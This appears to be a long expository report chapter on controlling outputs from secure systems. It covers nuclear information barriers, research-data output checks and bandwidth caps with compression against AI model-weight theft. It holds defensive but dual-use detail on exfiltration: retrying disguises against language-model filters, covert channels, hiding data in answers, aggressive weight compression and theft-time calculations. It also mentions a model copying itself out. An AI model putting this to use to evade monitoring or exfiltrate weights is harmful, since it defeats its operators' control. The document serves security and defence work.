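Nuclear disarmament has produced an extreme kind of guard called an information barrier. Inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. They could measure the radiation, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. The information barrier is a closed box containing the detector and a small computer. The computer compares the measurement with criteria both sides have agreed on, and the box shows only a green or red light.

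The United Kingdom and Norway began working on this together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the project also explored how a country without them could take part in an inspection without learning how to build them. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the state dismantling a weapon and Britain supplying the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source took the place of plutonium. A jointly developed information barrier reduced the measurement to a yes or no.

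This tested the procedure more than the physics, because cobalt-60 gives off two strong gamma rays that are easy to recognise, while plutonium has a much more crowded spectrum. Even with real plutonium, a green light would mean only that the object met the agreed criteria, which a lump of the right material could do without being a warhead.

Both sides also need to trust the box. The weapon's owner worries that it might record the measurement, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show green. It helps to design the box jointly, build several copies, and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. But once a copy has measured a real weapon, the weapon's owner has good reason not to let the inspectors take that copy home.

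A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but inspectors can learn more by asking repeatedly. Suppose a secret quantity lies between 0 and 1,000 units, and inspectors may choose the threshold for each test. If they first ask whether it is above 500, then halve the remaining range with each question, ten answers locate it to within one unit.

Even a fixed threshold can leak if the measurement is noisy. Let m be the true value, T the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the error. If the errors follow the normal distribution, whose cumulative function is Φ, the chance of a yes is

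P(yes) = Φ((m − T)/σ)

If inspectors who know σ get 84 green lights in 100 independent tests, they can infer that m is about one σ above T. To prevent this, the two sides can fix the question and the number of tests in advance and choose a threshold far from the expected value. If everyone expects a particular answer with 99% probability, a test reveals only about 0.08 bits on average.

### Which AI outputs suit a guard

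Some AI services need to send out very little data. A model that sorts customer complaints into 16 categories can send just a category number, and the guard only has to check that it lies between 1 and 16. Each label carries at most 4 bits, so at a million labels a day, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 5,500 years, provided that the timing and order of the labels carry no extra information. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit in 64 labels. The guard also can't detect whether the model has put a complaint in the wrong category, because it only checks that the label is allowed.

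Scores from a fixed list work the same way, so a laboratory could release many of its test results through a guard. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits. Forms are also suitable if every field has a short list of options, but a single box for "further comments" lets free text through.

Essays and chat answers are unsuitable because a schema would restrict their wording too much. Programs have a strict grammar, so a guard can parse them, delete the comments and rename the variables. But a programmer can still write the same function in many ways, and the choice between them can carry data. A program can also do harm after it arrives, and no general method can predict every program's behaviour from its text.

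Having people approve every answer before release wouldn't work for a large chat service. At 30 seconds per answer, reviewing a million answers a day would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts.

### Using a language model as the filter

A second language model could serve as the reader, since it can judge meaning and works much faster than a person. AI companies already use such filters against dangerous content. In 2025, Anthropic published results for its Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen prompts and answers for material such as help with chemical weapons. In an automated test on 10,000 artificial attack prompts, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version in January 2026.

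These figures concern harmful answers, not secrets leaving a network, but they suggest roughly what a filter that reads for meaning can achieve. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million answers a day would stop about 500 of them, few enough for people to review. The 4.4% of attacks missed is more worrying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried 50 different disguises would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one past the filter. The other attempts would probably raise alarms, so the operator would have to investigate blocked answers quickly. However, an intruder who had stolen a copy of the filter could test the disguises in private first.

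An attacker may also have written the text for the filter, including instructions meant to change its decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants guards to be as simple as possible because confidence in them falls as their complexity grows. Language models are a poor fit because they are among the most complex programs that could be used. A more capable model would also not solve the problem of data hidden in innocent wording.

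A language model is therefore safer as an additional filter than as the guard itself. It could return only "pass" or "hold" to a small program that controls the exit, and would be unable to edit the answer or override the other checks. An intruder who took over the filter could harm secrecy only by passing everything, or by leaking up to one bit per answer through the choice of which answers to hold. The schema and any volume limit would still apply.

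## Human checking of results leaving research data centres

Hospitals, tax offices and schools hold records that would be useful for research but are too private to publish. A trusted research environment (TRE), or research data centre, lets approved researchers analyse such records on its computers without taking any away. Researchers usually log in from their own laptops, see the data only on a remote screen, and can't copy and paste from it. They may take out results, such as a table or a graph, once a staff member has checked them. This checker reads a few tables and judges whether they would expose anybody, unlike a guard, which applies a fixed policy to thousands of similar messages.

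Many TREs organise their protections under the "Five Safes". *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) lists these as safe data (pseudonymised records, cut down to what the project needs), safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. The check on results is the last of the five, so the TRE has already trained the researcher and approved the project by then.

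The researcher chooses which results to submit, and a checker approves them or sends them back with comments. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, recommend that a second checker then review whatever the first approves. Practice varies, though. In the environment that *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes, the project's own chief investigator usually appoints the reviewer, who knows the data well but is less independent.

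### Minimum counts and dominance

A table of average incomes by town and occupation reveals a dentist's income if the town has only one dentist. The most common test therefore requires a minimum number of people behind each figure. ACRO, a free program by Preen and colleagues, applies such tests while researchers work, with a default minimum of 10.

Ten contributors may not be enough if one of them is very large. Suppose a table gives the total turnover of twelve firms as £1,000 million. The largest firm has £900 million, the second £60 million, and the other ten £4 million each. The second firm can subtract its own turnover from the total and conclude that the largest firm's is at most £940 million, which is within 5% of the actual figure.

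Two dominance tests catch this. The NK rule rejects a figure if the N largest contributors account for more than K% of the total. ACRO sets N to 2 and K to 90 by default, and the top two here account for 96%, so the table fails. The p% rule checks whether the small contributions are enough to obscure the largest. In Preen and colleagues' version, all contributions except the three largest must add up to at least p% of the largest, and the default for p is 10. The remaining nine firms have £36 million between them, which is 4% of the largest firm's £900 million, so the table also fails this test.

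Other statistics need different tests. A maximum or minimum is normally one person's value, so ACRO doesn't allow it for subgroups. A regression, which fits an equation to the data, can reproduce every person's value exactly if it has as many coefficients as people. The number of people must therefore usually exceed the number of coefficients by at least 10. Zeros can also disclose information, since a table showing that nobody in a village earns more than £20,000 reveals an upper limit on every villager's income.

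### Rules, exceptions and who decides

Under a rules-based system, a table with nine people in a cell fails if the minimum is ten, and the researcher cannot appeal. Ritchie and Elliot describe certainty as a main advantage of this model in *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Output Statistical Disclosure Control In Remote Access Environments*. Under a principles-based system, the tests are rules of thumb, and a researcher can ask for an exception by showing that the result reveals nothing sensitive, that it matters, and that the case is unusual. The checker makes the final decision.

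Most British TREs check outputs against principles rather than strict rules. Green and colleagues argue that centres with strict rules make exceptions anyway, so they still need trained staff, and may treat researchers unequally because nobody has written down the grounds for exceptions. This argument seems right for honest researchers with awkward data, but it is less reassuring when someone wants to smuggle data out, because under principles a persuasive story can get a result released after it fails a test. *SAFE Outputs*, HDR UK's specification for health data services, acknowledges that providers have no common standard for checking outputs.

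### How long checking takes and what it misses

TREs publish few figures on workload, delay or errors, and Green and colleagues found little agreement on what they should measure. *Five safes task execution service* describes a system that automatically sends an analysis to a TRE and returns the result. Two simple analyses of up to 100,000 synthetic patient records took 21 to 51 seconds from start to finish, which the paper calls negligible beside the usual wait for a person to review the result. In 2022 DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, warned that a shortage of staff for these reviews was stopping TREs from growing.

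Errors are harder to count because nobody knows about the ones both checkers miss. Green and colleagues suggest recording how many problems one checker misses and the other finds, which would make it possible to estimate how many both miss. Suppose two checkers separately review the same results. The first finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second checker found 12 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second checker catches about 60% of problems and that the 15 found came from a total of about 25. Together they found 23, so both missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because a problem that is hard for one person to spot tends to be hard for another. The method also requires both checkers to see everything, but Green and colleagues prefer to save time by showing the second only what the first has passed.

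### Two safe averages that reveal an income

A researcher reports that 41 people in a study have a mean income of £30,500. A later table, which leaves out one person with an incomplete questionnaire, gives a mean of £30,000 for the other 40. Both tables easily pass the minimum count. But anyone who knows who dropped out can work out that person's income:

41 × 30,500 − 40 × 30,000 = 1,250,500 − 1,200,000 = £50,500

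This is called differencing. Rounding makes it less exact. If the centre had rounded both means to the nearest £500, the missing income could lie anywhere between £30,250 and £70,750.

HBS (2026), which gives researchers access to Northern Irish health data, tells them to check for differencing between the tables in an output. This check would catch the example only if both tables were in the same request, but they might be a year apart or come from two projects that use the same records. ACRO doesn't look for differencing across tables. Preen and colleagues explain that it tests each result as the researcher produces it, and that the rules for comparing several results are often unclear.

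A checker who looks at each request separately will approve two averages that each look safe, even if together they reveal confidential information. Checkers therefore need a record of what has already been released. ERICA keeps a copy of every exported file, which helps, but somebody still has to compare each new result with the old ones. A thousand tables make 499,500 pairs, and some confidential information is revealed only when three or more tables are combined.

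### Differential privacy as a running budget

Differential privacy replaces these comparisons with a running total. The centre adds random noise to each result, so that the result would have been almost as likely if any one person's record had been different or missing. More exactly, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

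P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε means strong protection. Even someone who knows every record except one, as the reader with the two averages does, would struggle to infer the last.

Suppose the centre caps incomes at £100,000 and publishes noisy totals for groups whose sizes are already public. One person can change a total by at most £100,000, so a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 100,000/ε. If ε is 0.5, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about £283,000. Subtracting one total from the other now gives £50,500 plus an error of typically £400,000, which reveals almost nothing about the missing person. However, the mean income of the 40 people is also off by about £7,000, which makes it nearly useless. With 40,000 people, the error would be about £7.

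Each release loses some privacy, measured by ε, and these losses add up. Two releases with an ε of 0.5 each have a combined ε of at most 1. A centre that sets a lifetime budget of 2 for a dataset can answer four such questions and must then refuse all others, whoever asks. Asking the same question 100 times and averaging the noisy answers would cut the error to a tenth, but it would use a total ε of 50, which is 25 times the budget.

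Somebody has to choose the privacy budget, and queries on a popular dataset may use it up quickly. Differential privacy also hides only what depends on a single record. It would not hide an AI laboratory's training method, which shows up in the results as a whole.

### When the result is a trained model

Researchers increasingly want to export models they have trained on the records, such as one that predicts which patients will need intensive care. A model's weights are also a research result, but they can contain far more information than a table. Some types of model store part of the training data outright, and others can memorise records during training, so releasing the weights may also release the data.

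GRAIMATTER, a project that DARE UK funded in 2022, studied this problem. Its second draft, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models*, describes two main attacks:

- Membership inference finds out whether a person was in the training data. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, that reveals a diagnosis.
- Attribute inference fills in a missing fact. In a demonstration, an attacker knew a politician's age and several illnesses, queried a model many times, and found that the politician was probably overweight with slightly high blood pressure.

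The project found no actual breach of this kind in the literature, which it attributed to the field being young. In earlier interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign trusted research environments, it found that none had mature checks for models. Staff can't tell by looking at a model whether it reveals personal data, and most models are too large to read.

The draft recommends that researchers discuss the risks with the TRE before they start. The TRE should hold back some of the data so that staff can later compare the model's outputs for people in its training data with its outputs for similar people outside that data. Staff should then attack the model before release. If it is still risky, the TRE can limit who may query it and how often, although its answers can still leak information. The draft also asks TREs to keep a snapshot of the software that produced the model and to consider whether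 data protection law applies to the model itself. *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022), the version from the end of the project, still describes the recommendations as a draft to test in practice.

### The SACRO tools and later guidance

SACRO, a later project with many of the same people, produced software for both kinds of result. For tables and regressions, the program ACRO marks each result as a pass, a fail or a case for review, and a second program shows these ratings to the human checker. A pass means only that the result met the minimum tests.

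*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a tool for checking models. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings. A decision tree, for instance, sorts people into groups using a series of questions, and the usual default allows groups of one. After training, SACRO-ML attacks the model. Its harshest membership test gives the attacker the true lists of who was in the training data and who wasn't, because a TRE can't control which attacks people invent after release and wants to know the worst case. Its attribute inference test tries to fill in a missing fact about each person, then compares the success rates for people in the training data and people outside it. If the attack is right for 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, the ratio is 1.5. A useful model should help somewhat with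 guesses about anybody, so only a ratio above 1 counts as a leak.

It is less clear what to do with such a number. Green and colleagues wrote in 2024 that specialists agree on which models are definitely safe or unsafe, but that most models probably fall into a large area in between. How people will use the model matters too. Green's *Testing SACRO in the wild* reports on the table checker's first trials with real users. Some had statistical software that was too old, and the checker had trouble with one common command because that command prepared the data and ran the regression in a single step. The trials had not yet established how much time the checker saves.

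The newest guidance is cautious. UK LLC (2025), which runs a TRE for long-term population studies, lets researchers bring AI models in but not take them out. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues propose 28 recommendations, each with a priority and a person responsible. They also sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do, so that a low-risk model doesn't need the full set of checks. Someone has to judge the risk first, but data owners said in Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report* that they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects comfortably and relied on the TRE to guide them.

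### What an AI laboratory could copy

Some of a laboratory's releases resemble a TRE's. These can include a paper, a set of test scores, or a model fine-tuned on a customer's data and given to that customer. There are few such releases, and a delay of several days does little harm, so two people can check each one carefully. They also need a record of earlier releases, because releases that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. For example, if a paper says that a new model took ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, and a conference talk gives the predecessor's figure, anyone can calculate the new model's figure, which the laboratory may want to keep secret.

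HBS asks researchers to have the numbers behind a graph cleared for release, then draw the graph outside the data centre. An AI laboratory that did the same would have a short list of numbers to check instead of an image file, which could contain hidden data.

The main weakness is that TREs assume good faith. Green and colleagues consider it reasonable, on good evidence, to assume that researchers don't falsify results or hide information in files. A laboratory worried about spies, or about a model that writes its own reports, can't assume this. A fine-tuned model can hide an especially large amount of data. If it has a billion weights, changing the last binary digit of each could hide 125 megabytes that reviewers wouldn't see, while barely affecting the model's answers. It would be safer for trusted staff to retrain the model from approved code and data and release their own copy, though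 that could be expensive.

People can't read every answer that a large chat service sends, but they could check a random sample, as a few TREs do when staff are short. If they read one answer in 10,000, a service that sends a million answers a day would need 100 checks a day. A thief who sent out a terabyte of weights as text would need some 500 million answers, of which about 50,000 would be sampled. An encryption key fits in one answer and would almost certainly go unchecked. Sampling therefore works far better against the theft of weights than of keys, provided that the reviewers can recognise a piece of stolen data. If the thief has hidden the data in ordinary wording, the reviewers could read all 50,000 answers and notice nothing. Green and colleagues mention that some research centres instead limit how much material can leave.

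## Bandwidth caps that make model weights slow to steal

A bandwidth cap, which limits how much data can leave per hour or per day, can be a serious defence for model weights because they are so large. It does little for patient records, since one patient's record may fit on a page.

### Greenblatt's argument from size

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping how much data the servers can upload. If the servers send out less data over the model's whole working life than the weights contain, the operator could cap total uploads below the size of the weights. An intruder who had taken over every server still couldn't get the whole model out through the network.

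Whether a bandwidth cap can work depends on how much text a model generates compared with its size. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate how best to spend a training budget, suggest about 20 training tokens for each weight. Starting from that figure, Greenblatt argued that a laboratory's best model probably won't process more than ten or a hundred times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, because with more demand than that, the laboratory would do better to spend more on training a better model. Most of the tokens processed for users are also prompts, which don't have to be sent back.

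For example, a 1-terabyte model with a trillion weights trains on 20 trillion tokens. If it processes another 20 trillion for users and writes a tenth of them, it sends out 2 trillion tokens, or 4 terabytes at two bytes per token (a reasonable figure with light compression). With a hundred times as much use, it sends out 400 terabytes. Its lifetime output is therefore between 4 and 400 times the size of the weights, but the proposal works only if the output is smaller than the weights.

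Greenblatt hoped to close the gap by compressing the answers. In his example, a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. At two bytes per token, the books total 1,600 terabytes, or 16 times the size of the weights. Compressing them to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, would reduce the total to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

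The argument works best for a laboratory's most capable model. Laboratories also offer smaller, cheaper models that serve far more people and may generate many times more tokens than they have weights. Greenblatt thought a cap would protect these smaller models less well or cost more.

He acknowledged that his analysis was rough. He isn't a security expert, and he wrote the post in about four hours, after perhaps 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion. He gave about a 25% chance that a cap could, fairly cheaply, force attackers to defeat the building's physical security to get the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that restricting uploads and compressing answers would, with some effort, be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

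### A building with one exit

To enforce the cap, Greenblatt imagined a data centre with thick concrete walls, a Faraday cage (a metal shield that blocks radio signals) and a single entrance for people, electricity and cables. Once training starts, nothing leaves except people, and guards search and scan them on the way out. Staff work in groups of five and watch each other.

The outgoing cable gets the most attention. Splitters copy its signal to several separate devices, each of which counts the data. Some of these devices are made by a different process than ordinary network equipment, in case someone has tampered with the usual chips. The devices don't need an internet connection, because they can show the count on a screen for staff to read. Greenblatt also wanted the cable to be physically unable to carry data quickly, so that sending out the weights would take a long time even if all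 the counters failed. Incoming data could use separate one-way lines.

Counting bits is much simpler than judging content, so an operator could feasibly build several counters from scratch. But the counters miss covert channels such as packet timing. Greenblatt thought designers could make these channels negligible, but perhaps only if they also kept intruders off the computers that operate the cable.

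The cap can be lower when the volume of legitimate traffic crossing the boundary is smaller. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines next to it, in an intermediate zone with its own limit on what leaves. If the model writes several drafts and picks the best, the rejected drafts can stay inside, along with any reasoning that nobody needs to read.

Thieves could still try to smuggle out storage devices or drill through the walls. Greenblatt mentioned a small robot that is hidden in the building during construction and later drills its way out with the data. An intruder could also leave the weights where they are and use the model inside the data centre, without the operator's monitoring. He considered this less bad than losing the weights, but it could still do a lot of harm, and a cap on uploads wouldn't prevent it.

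### Anthropic's "preliminary" controls

Anthropic announced a cap of this kind in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, many of which followed practices common at other companies. Anthropic singled out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting weights, and its longer account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), also calls them experimental.

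The controls limit the rate of outbound traffic, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. That implies the limits weren't low enough yet, and the company gave no figure. It reported that setting a limit had an immediate benefit, because staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why. It also regarded the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks for the weights, in case those become necessary.

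In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims only that its bandwidth limits make moving "multi-terabyte model weights" out slower and easier to detect. The company's ASL-3 security isn't meant to stop state attackers with newly discovered methods, or insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. Anthropic repeated this description of the limits in an April 2026 risk assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. When it considered whether the model might copy itself out and operate on its own, it rated weight security, together with monitoring and other blocking measures, as only a "weak" reason for confidence. It relied more on its finding that the model was unlikely to try.

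Anthropic's list of ten controls still included the bandwidth limits in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account on the security blog ai.rud.is. But Anthropic had blacked out the caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have important exceptions.

The same account describes an incident in April that a cap couldn't have prevented. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key, and with it they gained access to several models, including Mythos Preview, without taking any weights.

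A bandwidth cap also protects only the copies of the weights behind it. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are no more secure than the firms that host them. In its 2025 account, Anthropic requires outside hosts to have equivalent security. Its examples include penetration tests and limits on who has access, but not bandwidth caps.

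### How to calculate the days to steal a model

The time a theft takes depends on the size of the weights after compression, the cap, and how much of the cap the thief can use:

days to steal = compressed weight size / (daily cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 terabyte a day. A thief who uses the whole cap needs 2 days, or 3 hours if the thief can first compress the weights by a factor of 16, to 125 gigabytes. A thief who uses only 1% of the cap needs 200 days without compression, or 12.5 days with it.

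A thief would struggle to use the whole cap for long, because customers would stop getting answers and complain. But an operator has to set the cap above average traffic to handle busy hours. If customers use half the cap on average, the thief could use the other half and finish stealing the uncompressed weights in 4 days without delaying many answers. Traffic would then be double its normal level, which the operator should notice. To avoid raising traffic, the thief has to hide data inside real answers, where much less fits. Greenblatt expected that hiding a lot of data this way would make the answers strange or noticeably worse.

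Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a similar formula for a model they take to be about as large as GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. They assume that the thief controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. This amounts to 0.02% of all traffic. They also assume compression by a factor of 32, which they describe as extreme. Their assumptions give these times:

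| What each user receives per day | Without compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The hidden share of a tenth is an estimate for text, and Brown and colleagues apply it to the other media for simplicity. The table still shows how much protection an operator loses by sending video through the same exit. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the point where finished text, sound and pictures go out to users. The exit nearest the weights then has to carry only the language model's own output. This helps only if the language model doesn't generate the pictures and sound itself.

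### How far a thief can compress the weights

Operators compress weights to save memory, but they need the model to still run quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights further, because they have time after the theft to repair the damage with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from 2024, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have roughly 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model, trained it again briefly, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

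| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Repairing it used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, so the compressed weights did preserve most of what the exam tests. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

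The copy is probably worse than its exam score suggests. On ordinary web text, its average prediction error (log loss) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, so a thief with more computing power could probably do better.

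Brown and colleagues also suggest that a thief might compress a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, by a factor of 160. They base this estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and they didn't fully test the compressed model. Larger models may well be easier to compress, so the estimate shouldn't be dismissed, but it is too uncertain to base a cap on.

The factor of 16 also assumes that the operator stores 16 bits per weight, but many services already use 8 or 4. Compressing to 1.15 bits shrinks an 8-bit file only about 7 times and a 4-bit file about 3.5 times. If the 2 terabytes in the earlier example consist of 2 trillion weights at 8 bits each, a thief using the whole cap needs about 7 hours instead of 3.

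Someone who wants an exact copy can compress the weights much less. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of the weights in several open models, which limits how far anyone can compress them without changing a value. Weights in a common 16-bit format could shrink by a factor of about 1.5, and those in two widely used compact formats by 1.1 to 1.3. Some plain 4-bit formats could shrink much more, by a factor of 6 to 10. With compression by a factor of 1.5, stealing the 2-terabyte model still takes 32 hours.

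The operator can try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for patterns that compression exploits, but the penalty made the model only 3 to 10% harder to compress. For now, it is probably more useful to assume that a thief can compress well and to set a lower cap.

### How much text a service sends

If a large AI company sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, its bandwidth cap can't be lower than that. If its best model also takes up 1 terabyte, a thief who could use the whole cap would need one day to steal the model. Both figures are plausible for late 2025, but they may be too low.

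OpenAI's service for software developers handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of these were output tokens of two bytes each, the service sent about 1.7 terabytes a day. Google handled roughly a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025, twice as many as in May. On the same assumptions, it sent almost 7 terabytes a day. Ten data centres sharing that output equally would each send about 700 gigabytes a day. Traffic has presumably grown a lot since then.

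Models have grown too. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion weights and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. At 4 or 8 bits per weight, these models would take up between 1.5 and 6 terabytes. A fair guess is that both the weights and a busy data centre's daily output are between 1 and 10 terabytes. Stealing the uncompressed weights would then take between about 2 hours and 10 days if the thief used the whole cap.

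These figures count against the strong version of Greenblatt's proposal, which limits the data sent out over a model's lifetime to less than the size of its weights. A data centre that sends 1 terabyte a day sends about 180 terabytes in six months, which is 18 to 180 times the size of such a model. Unless the operator can compress answers by a similar factor, that limit would cut off customers long before the model is obsolete. A daily cap is still practical, though it only slows a thief down.

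A separate estimate comes from research on how countries might check that others aren't training large AI models, under an arms-control-style agreement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, propose capping the bandwidth between groups of chips, because training needs far more of it than answering users does. They calculate that a group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, needs to send about 1.4 megabytes per second, or about 0.12 terabytes a day.

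At one byte per weight, such a group could send out the entire model in about five and a half days without exceeding its normal output. An intruder who controlled a hundred groups with the same weights could have each send a different hundredth of the file and finish in about 80 minutes. Capping each group separately is therefore not enough if the intruder can reach many of them. The speed of the theft depends on the total that all the compromised machines can send, and a larger service needs a larger total.

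Sarbakysh and Moskvin also found in their tests that answering requests used little bandwidth, but loading the model onto the chips exceeded their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. An operator can avoid this problem by capping only outgoing data, since the weights are coming in. Sending a new model from the site that trained it to other sites is harder because it requires an exception to the cap, which a thief could try to exploit. Greenblatt suggested physically carrying the weights to the other site.

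### Three speeds of theft

Stealing model weights can take too little time for anyone to respond, or it can take days or weeks, or months or years. Without a bandwidth cap, the theft can easily finish before anyone responds, and the operator can then use an alarm only to learn what was taken. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test equipment illustrates the danger, although they built it for another purpose. Their monitor sampled traffic every 15 seconds and averaged it over five minutes. The network link could carry 100 gigabits per second, so 3.75 terabytes could pass during one five-minute period.

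A hard cap can stretch the theft to days or weeks. It doesn't end the theft, though, and an intruder whom nobody notices will eventually get everything. The operator also needs a way to detect the intruder and somebody who can cut the line. If the chance of detection is p per day and the theft takes T days, Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of finishing undetected at

P(success) = (1 − p)^T

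Slowing a thief down does little good if the operator is very unlikely to detect the theft. With a 10% chance of detection per day, a thief who needs 2 days succeeds 81% of the time, one who needs 12.5 days succeeds 27% of the time, and one who needs 200 days has practically no chance. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day in the text-only case from their table. The 6,000-day theft then succeeds about 0.2% of the time, but compressing the weights by a factor of 32 raises this to 83%.

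The formula leaves out the time between the alarm and the response. If staff need R days to investigate and disconnect the servers, the alarm must come by day T − R, so the exponent becomes T − R. In the 12.5-day theft, a two-day response raises the thief's chances from 27% to 33%. In a 3-hour theft, a response that takes 3 hours is too late, however good the detector is. The operator should therefore decide beforehand who may disconnect a service that earns money, possibly at night and for an alarm that may be false.

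The formula also treats the daily chance of detection as fixed, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A thief who sends more data per day finishes sooner but should be easier to notice. Good monitoring pushes the thief to send less per day, which can stretch the theft to months or years. Recomputing answers to look for hidden data could reduce the daily amount further.

A thief who copies the weights slowly may not finish before the operator replaces the model, and an incomplete set of weights is worth much less than a full one. The operator can also regularly rearrange the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. Greenblatt mentioned this idea, and Brown and colleagues tested a version of it. They could easily undo the rearrangement for one layer of a small model, but recovering the whole model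 was much harder. Rearranging the weights may slow a thief down, but it is too early to rely on it.

Brown and colleagues had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. They could still read the 128-bit mark without error after training the model further, although they didn't test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. The mark doesn't slow the theft, but if the stolen model turns up later, the operator could use the mark to work out which servers to investigate.

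## Compressing model outputs so that the cap can be lower

A bandwidth cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so an operator who wants a lower cap has to send the same answers in fewer bits. Ordinary compression programs mostly look for repeated strings of characters. A language model can compress text much further because it predicts the next word well.

### A weak model on both sides of the boundary

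Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes the basic design. An inner data centre holds the strong model, whose weights need protecting, and an outer data centre deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the operator could tolerate, such as an older model or one that anybody can download. A request then works like this:

1. The outer centre gives the user's question a number and sends both inward.
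2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner centre runs the weak model over the answer and records only what the weak model couldn't predict.
4. This record crosses the boundary along with the question's number.
5. The outer centre uses its own copy of the weak model to rebuild the answer, then sends it to the user.

If the strong model chooses its tokens at random, the outer centre also sends in a sampling seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Both sides then have the same random numbers, which could let them record the answer in fewer bits, though Greenblatt wasn't certain exactly how the coding should work.

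The operator can save more bits by training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and by training the strong model to write short answers that the weak one predicts well. But the more closely the weak model imitates the strong one, the more it is worth stealing, and one copy of it is kept outside the protected area.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding turns predictions into bits by representing a whole answer as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the answer has two tokens. The weak model gives the first token a probability of 90%, so that token gets the range from 0 to 0.9, and the alternatives share the rest. The model gives the second token a probability of 10%, so that token gets a tenth of the first token's range, say from 0.81 to 0.9.

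The inner centre sends the binary digits 1101, which stand for 0.8125. Any binary fraction that starts with those digits lies between 0.81 and 0.9. The outer centre calculates the same ranges with its own copy of the weak model, so it can work out both tokens.

Unlikely tokens lead to narrower ranges, which take more digits to specify. A token with probability p costs about

−log₂ p bits

This is 0.15 bits for a token predicted with 90% probability, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%. The two tokens in the example take about 3.5 bits together, which rounds up to 4. The rounding happens only once per answer, so it adds little to the size of a long one.

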